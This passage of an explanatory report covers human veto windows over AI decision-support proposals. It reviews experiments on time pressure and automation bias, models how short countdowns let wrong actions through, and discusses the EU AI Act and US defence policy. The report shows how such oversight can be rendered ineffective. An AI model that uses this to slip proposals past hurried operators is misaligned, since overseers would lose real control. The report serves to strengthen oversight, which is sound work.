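In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not significantly change the rate of wrongful acceptance when the recommendation came with the problem (56% with timers, 51% without, p = .13). After one block with timers, participants kept working quickly when the timers were removed, just as students in a target identification experiment had kept complying with their aid after the time pressure ended. An experimenter who alternates hurried and unhurried work can therefore underestimate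 the effect of time pressure.

Participants who followed the AI's poor recommendations more than most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half as well. In an exploratory analysis of hard problems under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that these participants scored 55% when the recommendation came with the problem and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Other participants scored about the same either way but were faster when the recommendation came with the problem. Requiring an answer first may therefore slow some people down without improving their scores.

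### Why time can work in both directions

Psychologists have long found that people start from whatever answer they have, called an anchor, and adjust away from it with effort, often stopping too soon. When the AI answers first, its answer can become the anchor, and a person with little time stays close to it. People who have already answered are anchored to their own answer instead, and keep it if they have little time to reconsider. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, use this idea to reconcile the results of Rastogi's and Cao's teams.

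A simplified version of the model in *Deciding Fast and Slow* shows how one process can produce both results. If the two possible answers start out equally likely, then

odds in favour of the AI's answer = Eᵃ × Aᵇ,

where E is the odds from the evidence in the case and A is the odds from the AI's advice. The exponents a and b show how much of each the person takes in, with 1 meaning all of it. Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring on the AI by a value of b greater than 1.

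Suppose the evidence favours a different answer by 4 to 1, so that E is 1/4, and the advice is worth 3 to 1. A person who takes in both arrives at odds of 3/4 and rejects the advice. If the person has time to take in only half of the evidence (a = 0.5), E counts as 1/2, the odds become 3/2 and the person accepts. Here b is still 1, so the hurried person accepts because they have seen too little of the evidence to overrule the advice, not because they have given the advice too much weight.

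Now suppose somebody has already studied a case and favours their own answer by 2 to 1. The advice, again with a strength of 3 to 1, favours the other answer. A person who considers it fully puts the odds at 3 to 2 in favour of the advised answer and switches. If they have time to take in only half of the advice (b = 0.5), it counts as about 1.7 to 1, the odds for the advised answer fall to about 0.87 to 1, and they keep their first answer.

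The other results fit this account reasonably well. The people judging faces had little time before their first answer and unlimited time after the advice, so they began with weak opinions and could consider the advice fully. The pathologists had given their first estimates two weeks earlier, so the AI's figure in effect arrived with the image. Among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first, the timers shortened the time both before and after the advice, which would push acceptance in opposite directions and could explain the smaller increase. In luggage screening, too, a shorter time limit reduced the performance of people with an aid only when the aid gave its advice before the inspection.

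This explanation was made after the fact, though. The experiments used different tasks, measures and time limits, and the only one that tested both arrangements could not clearly separate their effects. An operator with a veto is most like the participants who saw the AI's answer from the start, because the operator's countdown begins when the proposal appears.

### Clinicians who had already decided

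Mastrianni and colleagues studied 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians trained to make urgent decisions, from six American health systems. The clinicians heard recorded reports about 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether a blood transfusion and brain surgery were necessary for each child. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and a countdown gave the clinicians 30 more seconds after it ended. They made every decision themselves and had no veto.

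In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a simulated AI system displayed the findings as they came up in the recording, highlighting abnormal ones, and in half of the cases it also added recommendations at the end. Three quarters of the recommendations were right.

Clinicians' odds of making the right decision were 1.8 times as high with the findings and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The findings alone made no significant difference, and neither did adding recommendations to them. The clinicians took no longer to decide with AI support, and they ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions. All the clinicians had the same 30 extra seconds, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of a shorter limit.

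The clinicians made many decisions too early for the recommendations to influence them. In about half of all cases, they chose an initial answer before hearing any examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the system had a recommendation, they answered and moved on before it appeared.

Clinicians who did see a recommendation seldom changed their answers. They corrected 15 of their 66 initial wrong answers when the AI was right, and abandoned only two of their 31 initial right answers when it was wrong. In 34 of the 71 decisions in which they saw a wrong recommendation, they ended up with the same wrong answer as the AI. As with the faces, people had made most of these errors independently, since in 26 of the 34 decisions the clinicians had chosen that answer before they saw the recommendation.

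These figures also cast some doubt on how much the recommendations helped. Clinicians chose some of their final answers before the end of the report, when no recommendation was yet on the screen. Of these answers, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 56% in the cases without AI support. Later corrections raised the first figure by removing some wrong answers from the count, but putting the 16 corrected answers back lowers it only to about 61%. Chance or differences between the groups of cases may account for part of the advantage.

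Eighteen of the clinicians said they had taken the recommendations into account, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A surgical trainee worried that they would be afraid to contradict the system in a real emergency.

In an emergency, the AI receives most information at the same time as the medical team. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation may rest on too little information, while a late one may arrive after the team has committed to a plan. Giving people more time after the recommendation will achieve little if they have stopped thinking about the question.

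### People who take longer by choice

People may also take longer because more is at stake. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures from 40 pictures, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and stood to lose a larger bonus for mistakes. Participants had no time limit or veto.

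The group with more at stake spent longer on the AI-assisted diagnoses but accepted more of the AI's errors. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the typical person in this group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the other group (p = .054).

In the group with less at stake, participants who took longer were more likely to keep their own answers, whether right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, each extra standard deviation of decision time roughly tripled the odds that they kept a right answer (odds ratio 3.09). According to the abstract, people under raised stakes increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer. But on the usual reading of the model, the published figures imply that time made almost no difference under raised stakes, because the odds ratio for the difference between the groups was 0.32, and 3.09 × 0.32 is about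 1.

The participants chose how long to take, and people generally spend longer on the cases they find hardest, so these results cannot show what a longer decision window would do. They do suggest that extra time does little to help people who cannot tell whether their own judgement is sound, which Johnson offers as a possible explanation.

Language models can produce a fluent argument for any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation from a language model. The explanations made participants rely more on the AI, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also led to much slower responses, although response times varied widely from person to person.

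The experiment imposed no time limit and gave nobody a veto. Each explanation appeared word by word, and the researchers began timing the response only once the text was complete. If a countdown had started when the prediction appeared, participants would have spent part of it waiting for the text to finish.

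## Designing a veto for AI decision support

A designer who puts a countdown on an AI system's proposals has to decide when it starts, how long it runs and what the system does when it ends. Designers can't take the answers directly from experiments. Liu and colleagues tested a real veto under two time limits but did not report how many of the software's wrong selections went through under each. Designers can still break the operator's task into steps, estimate how long each step takes and test the result.

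### What the window must contain

Before the countdown ends, the operator has to notice the proposal, understand what the system is about to do, verify it against other evidence and, if it is wrong, stop it. Only part of the window is available for verification:

time to verify = window − time to notice − time to understand − time to act.

An operator who is busy with something else can use up most of the veto window before noticing the prompt. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control. In a 30-second window, that would leave about three seconds. The delay will differ from job to job, but designers who start the countdown when a box appears are assuming that somebody is ready to read it.

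Operators may not respond to added alerts. Kahn and colleagues recount that in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. Saghafian and colleagues report that displays felt on the body may direct attention better than lights or sounds. Such a display might get an operator to look at the screen a few seconds sooner, but the operator would still have to work out whether the AI's proposal was right.

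Operators take longer to understand an action if the prompt leaves out part of it. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected, so a prompt should include any side effects. It should also be short, because the operator has to read it within the time allowed for a veto.

Operators cannot verify a proposal until the evidence exists. In the simulation with four armed drones, commanders often withdrew a target shortly before the attack, which left operators little time to respond, however early the box appeared. If a pending action can wait, a system could restart the countdown whenever a new message about it arrives.

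The stop command also needs time to take effect. If a satellite link delays the command by two seconds, a veto in the last two seconds of the countdown comes too late. The displayed countdown should reach zero at the last moment when a veto still works.

### Two hundred proposals, ten of them wrong

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the veto window can matter. Suppose a system makes 200 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and the operator starts checking each one at once. Checking times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow checks, with a median of 12 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of checks therefore take between 7 and 20 seconds. A finished check catches 90% of wrong proposals and never stops a right one. If the operator has not finished when time runs out, the system acts.

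The share of checks that the operator finishes within a window of w seconds is

F(w) = Φ(ln(w / 12) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an 8-second window, F is 0.209, and the number of wrong actions that go through is

10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.209) ≈ 8.1.

The table also shows what would happen under strict approval, in which operators approve only proposals they have finished checking, and proposals not approved before the window closes are not carried out.

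| Window | Checks finished | Wrong actions with a veto | Wrong actions with strict approval | Right actions lost with strict approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 42 | 8.1 | 0.2 | 150 |
| 12 seconds | 100 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 95 |
| 30 seconds | 193 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6 |

With 30 seconds, a veto and strict approval give similar results because the operator finishes nearly every check. With 8 seconds, the veto lets most of the errors through, while strict approval stops nearly all of them but also blocks about 150 of the 190 correct actions.

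Few operators would accept losing that many. If they start approving actions they have not finished checking, approval lets through the same 8.1 wrong actions as the veto, and if they stop checking altogether, all 10 go through. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study had to consent before the automation acted, but they still missed many conflicts when short of time.

The example's assumptions favor the operator. They leave out the time needed to notice the proposal and press the button. If those steps take four seconds, a 12-second window is equivalent to the example's 8-second window. The example also assumes that a finished check catches 90% of errors, whereas participants in the later vehicle experiment rejected only about 73% of wrong advice with up to 25 seconds to decide. If a finished check catches 70%, a 30-second window lets through about 3.2 wrong actions, and even unlimited time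 would let through three. Beyond a certain window length, a designer gains more by improving the check than by adding time.

### When the next proposal arrives

The average check in this example takes 12 × e^(0.125), or about 13.6 seconds, because the slow checks pull the average above the median. If one proposal arrives every 20 seconds, checking fills about 68% of the operator's time. That is manageable, although about 15% of checks last longer than 20 seconds and cut into the time for the next proposal.

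If a proposal arrives every 10 seconds, the operator would need 13.6 seconds to check each one. They can finish at most about 74% of the checks, so at least 3.4 of every 10 wrong actions go through while proposals keep arriving at that rate. Longer countdowns cannot fix this, because they only let more unchecked proposals pile up.

Irregular arrivals cause trouble even at the manageable rate. If proposals arrive at random and the operator finishes every check in turn, the average wait before the operator starts on a new proposal is

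λE(T²) / (2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, T is the checking time and ρ is the share of the operator's time that checking fills. With an average of one proposal every 20 seconds, this gives 0.05 × 237 / (2 × 0.32), or about 18.5 seconds. More than half of a 30-second countdown would typically pass before the operator looked at the proposal.

To choose the length of the veto window, a designer needs to know how fast proposals will arrive at the busiest times and what other work the operator has. Limiting how many proposals can be open at once protects the operator's checking time better than lengthening each countdown. Chinnis and colleagues' air-defence simulation offers some support for this, since participants used a veto less effectively when tracks arrived every four seconds than when they arrived every 11.

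If the system limits how many proposals the operator reviews, it has to delay the rest, drop them or carry them out without review. It could send the operator only its low-confidence proposals, as in Chinnis and colleagues' screening version, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how often its high-confidence proposals are wrong.

The right limit also varies between operators, and one that suits an experienced tester may overload a new recruit. Saghafian and colleagues review research on remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at handling several alarms at once.

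### What the system does when time runs out

With an 8-second window, time runs out on 158 of the 200 proposals before the operator finishes checking, so the timeout rule determines most of the outcomes.

Suppose that a wrong action costs C and that losing a right action costs L. Among the unchecked proposals, 5% are wrong, so acting by default is the better rule when

0.05 × C < 0.95 × L, or C / L < 19.

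The system should act on an unchecked proposal if a wrong action would do less than 19 times as much harm as losing a right one, and stop if it would do more. This threshold is the odds that an unchecked proposal is right, so it does not depend on the length of the window. It assumes that wrong proposals take no longer to check than right ones. They may take longer, because the operator has to resolve a contradiction. Errors would then be more common among the unchecked proposals than among proposals overall, and the threshold would be below 19.

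The drone simulation's scoring treated attacking a withdrawn target as about as bad as missing an opportunity, so firing by default was clearly right under that scoring. With real weapons, attacking a target that commanders have withdrawn could easily be more than 19 times as bad as missing an opportunity.

Often the system can do something temporary instead. A drone can circle, and a bank can leave a payment pending. A pause might have saved the Tornado in 2003 by giving the Patriot system time to reclassify it.

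Operators need less evidence of an error to justify pausing an action than cancelling it. Suppose that a wrong action causes 100 units of harm, cancelling a right action causes 20, and briefly pausing a right action causes 1. Cancelling is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 20/120, or about 17%. If the pause gives the operator enough time to determine whether the action is right, pausing is worthwhile above 1/101, or about 1%. If 5% of proposals are wrong, the operator should therefore pause every proposal they have not checked. The system should then pause these proposals by default, so that the operator doesn't have to pause each one manually.

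A pause may also be easier for an operator to defend to colleagues. Some clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried that they could lose their team's trust or face legal consequences if they departed from an AI recommendation. Physicians whom the researchers interviewed beforehand were concerned about disagreements that went into a patient's record. An operator with similar worries might hesitate to cancel an action outright.

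None of the experiments with a real veto tested a pause button, so its benefits are still unproven. Pausing also does not suit every action, since an aircraft on a collision course cannot wait and a circling drone eventually runs out of fuel. Operators who pause too often build up a backlog that they must deal with later.

### Where delay costs more than error

In the example, strict approval lost 150 right actions only because each opportunity disappeared after 8 seconds. If the actions could have waited, the operator could have checked all 200 in about 45 minutes and let through one wrong action. Before choosing a veto, a designer should find out whether outside events impose the deadline or whether it exists only to keep the software from waiting.

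Some decisions have real deadlines. A ballistic missile may arrive before an operator can finish checking, and the defenders may lose far more by failing to fire than by wasting an interceptor. A pilot may be told to climb at once to avoid another aircraft. Kenny and Fern's drone pilots followed more of these instructions when a ready-made change took effect unless they objected.

A veto suits these cases if the system is seldom wrong and failing to act would do serious harm. But in the example, an operator with 8 seconds stops only 1.9 of the 10 errors. The veto may still be well worth having if each error could kill someone, though most of the safety comes from the system's own accuracy. The people who approve such a system should therefore judge it almost as if it had no operator.

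A system may also need different timeout rules for different proposals. A Patriot battery, for example, could fire by default at ballistic missiles but wait for an operator's approval before firing at aircraft. Separate rules would help only if the system could tell missiles from aircraft, and in 2003 Patriot batteries misclassified aircraft as missiles.

### Making the check faster and better

In the example, the window's benefit depends on its length relative to the median checking time, so halving the checking time helps as much as doubling the window. If a better display cut the median from 12 seconds to 6, a 12-second window would let through 1.7 wrong actions instead of 5.5.

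Showing contrary evidence beside the proposal is one way to save that time. A veto box that included the latest messages about the target would have saved the drone operators a search and reminded those who had forgotten the messages. Experiments with pilots using status and command displays also suggest that people need to see the condition that prompted an instruction, especially if the instruction may be wrong.

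It is difficult to choose what evidence to show the operator. Software that could reliably detect the evidence against its own proposal could withdraw the proposal, so the most useful evidence is often material that the system did not use or could not interpret, such as a recent message or a reading from a separate sensor. If the display shows only the system's own inputs, the operator cannot tell from it that an input is missing.

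Mastrianni and colleagues tried out several mock-up displays on emergency physicians before their experiment. Some separated the findings in favour of a treatment from those against it. Six of the nine physicians said they preferred mock-ups that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time, but the researchers did not measure which layout exposed more errors. One surgical trainee in the later experiment warned that a summary could emphasise the wrong finding or play down missing information.

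A designer could instead ask for the operator's own judgement before revealing the proposal. In luggage screening, a shorter time limit did less harm when the advice came after the inspection. But Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which delaying the advice, or requiring a provisional answer first, made people less likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Users also rated such systems as less useful. Asking for the operator's judgement first on a random tenth of proposals would take less time than doing so on all of them, and would still show how accurate operators are without advice.

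In the research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, explanations reduced overreliance in some experiments and increased it in others. They may help more when a task is difficult or the reward is high, because people then have more reason to study them. A countdown makes studying them harder, and in the uncrewed-vehicle task, a more transparent display did not offset the effect of the 12-second limit.

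Clinicians may not want much explanation in an emergency. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians, 17 wanted a decision aid to show the recommended treatment and 15 wanted the patient information behind it, but only three wanted details of the model's performance. One physician who saw a "medium risk" label in a mock-up wanted to know whether the system was recommending the treatment. A clear recommendation is quick to read but also easy to accept without checking.

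A counterfactual explanation describes how a system's output would change if an input were different. When the operator has little time to veto, it may be more practical than a long account of the system's reasoning. For example, "Attack valid unless headquarters has withdrawn the target" would direct the operator to the one fact to verify. It is not known whether such prompts help operators catch more errors under a deadline, and they would fail whenever the system selected the wrong fact.

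Operators also need practice at finding errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to systems that might be less capable. They also report that untrained drivers can misunderstand driver assistance after only a few trips. Training operators only with flawless demonstrations could lead those with a veto to make the same mistakes.

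Trainers can plant wrong proposals in practice sessions, then show operators which ones they missed and what evidence would have revealed the errors. Skitka's follow-up experiment gives some support for explaining errors in advance, though the explanations reduced only errors of commission. None of the experiments with a real veto compared operators trained on planted errors with operators who weren't. The effect of this training may fade if real errors are rare, so operators would probably need refresher sessions.

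Software updates can also make training outdated. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added stronger alerts through an update. According to Kahn and colleagues, drivers received no training, only written notes that they could skip. An update that changes which errors an AI system makes could similarly leave operators looking for errors it no longer makes.

### Testing a veto before use

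A test of a veto has to include wrong proposals in cases where the testers know the correct answer. Operators should not know which proposals are wrong, and the testers must make sure the system cannot actually carry them out. Some wrong proposals should contradict evidence on the screen, and others should be detectable only if the operator remembers a message or consults another source. If operators catch only the errors that contradict the screen, the display needs improvement.

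Testers should measure the catch rate at four or more window lengths to find where the benefit of extra time levels off. They should also count how often operators stop correct proposals.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45% to 60%, testers need to plant about 170 wrong proposals at each of the two window lengths. If 5% of proposals are wrong, that means 3,400 proposals per window length, or about 19 hours of work at one every 20 seconds. This calculation assumes that decisions are independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so testers should spread the work over many operators.

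Making a quarter of the proposals wrong would cut the 19 hours to less than four. But people who meet an error every minute or two will probably search harder than people who meet one a week. A test with frequent errors can rule out a bad design, since operators who miss common errors are unlikely to do better when errors are rare, but it cannot establish the catch rate in normal use.

The log should distinguish between proposals that the operator examined and allowed, proposals that the operator was still examining when time ran out, and proposals that nobody opened, because under a veto the system carries out all three. To tell them apart, the log can record which evidence the operator opened and when. This record can show that an operator did not check a document because they never opened it, though it can't prove that they read the ones they did open.

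These logs remain useful after the system enters service, when nobody can tell immediately which proposals are wrong. In the example, the operator would run out of time before finishing the check on 79% of proposals with an 8-second window, 50% with 12 seconds and 3% with 30 seconds. A supervisor who saw the 79% figure would know, before any accident, that the veto was offering little protection.

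Testers also need to reproduce the conditions in which the veto is most likely to fail: the busiest arrival rate, the operator's other duties, and long quiet spells in which nothing goes wrong. They should run the same cases with no operator, to measure what the veto adds, and with an approval system, to measure how much worse the results are when the system acts by default.

### What the rules require

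The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system.

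Article 14 sets no minimum decision window and generally prescribes neither approval nor a veto, but it does require oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. If a provider's logs showed that most countdowns ended before the operator had finished checking, the provider would have difficulty arguing that its oversight was effective.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. A veto with a countdown would not comply, because it does not require their approval. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Skitka's experiment with pairs gives some reason for caution about the benefit, since adding a second crew member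 did not reduce errors, although her pairs were not required to verify anything separately.

The duty to make operators aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since instructions to verify did not reliably help Skitka's participants. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier add that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. This matters for a veto because the provider may set the countdown while the deployer decides how many proposals each operator handles, and either can make the other's precautions useless.

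These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The main roll-out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* ends on the second date.

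The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security, a law and policy website, equates this second category with having a human "on the loop", a common name for a veto.

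The directive defines the operator's opportunity to intervene in terms of the harm that might result, not in seconds. It also requires a weapon to stop or seek further input from the operator if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. This requirement concerns the time allowed for the attack rather than the time an operator has to object, so it does not ban a weapon from acting by default when the operator doesn't respond.

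It also recognises the case for a veto where delay is dangerous. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles or occupied bases against time-critical or saturation attacks do not need this approval if they attack equipment and not people. They must still undergo realistic testing, and their displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take.

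The directive's wording may have changed since then. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It calls for controllable AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, but doesn't specify how much time they should have to do so. It also orders standard methods for testing AI and new training in its limitations, either of which could cover planted errors and decision windows.

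The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write into law the existing principle that personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill did not describe what that judgment would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. The requirement could therefore appear to be met whether an officer has eight seconds to veto an attack or eight minutes to approve one.

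Australia has a similar gap. Its March 2026 policy on defence AI sets out principles but no operational standard, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The article offers five draft procedures for individual units to use until formal doctrine appears. General guidance on automation bias does not fill the gap either, since Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints can worsen or reduce the bias but do not address them in their recommendations.

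UN Regulation No 171, on driver assistance, sets a minimum of three seconds' warning before a car changes lanes by itself. In the worked example, an operator with three seconds would finish fewer than 1% of checks. An attentive driver is in a better position because they have already done much of the checking by watching the road and mirrors before the warning appears. A driver who has been looking at a phone has to do all of it within the three seconds.
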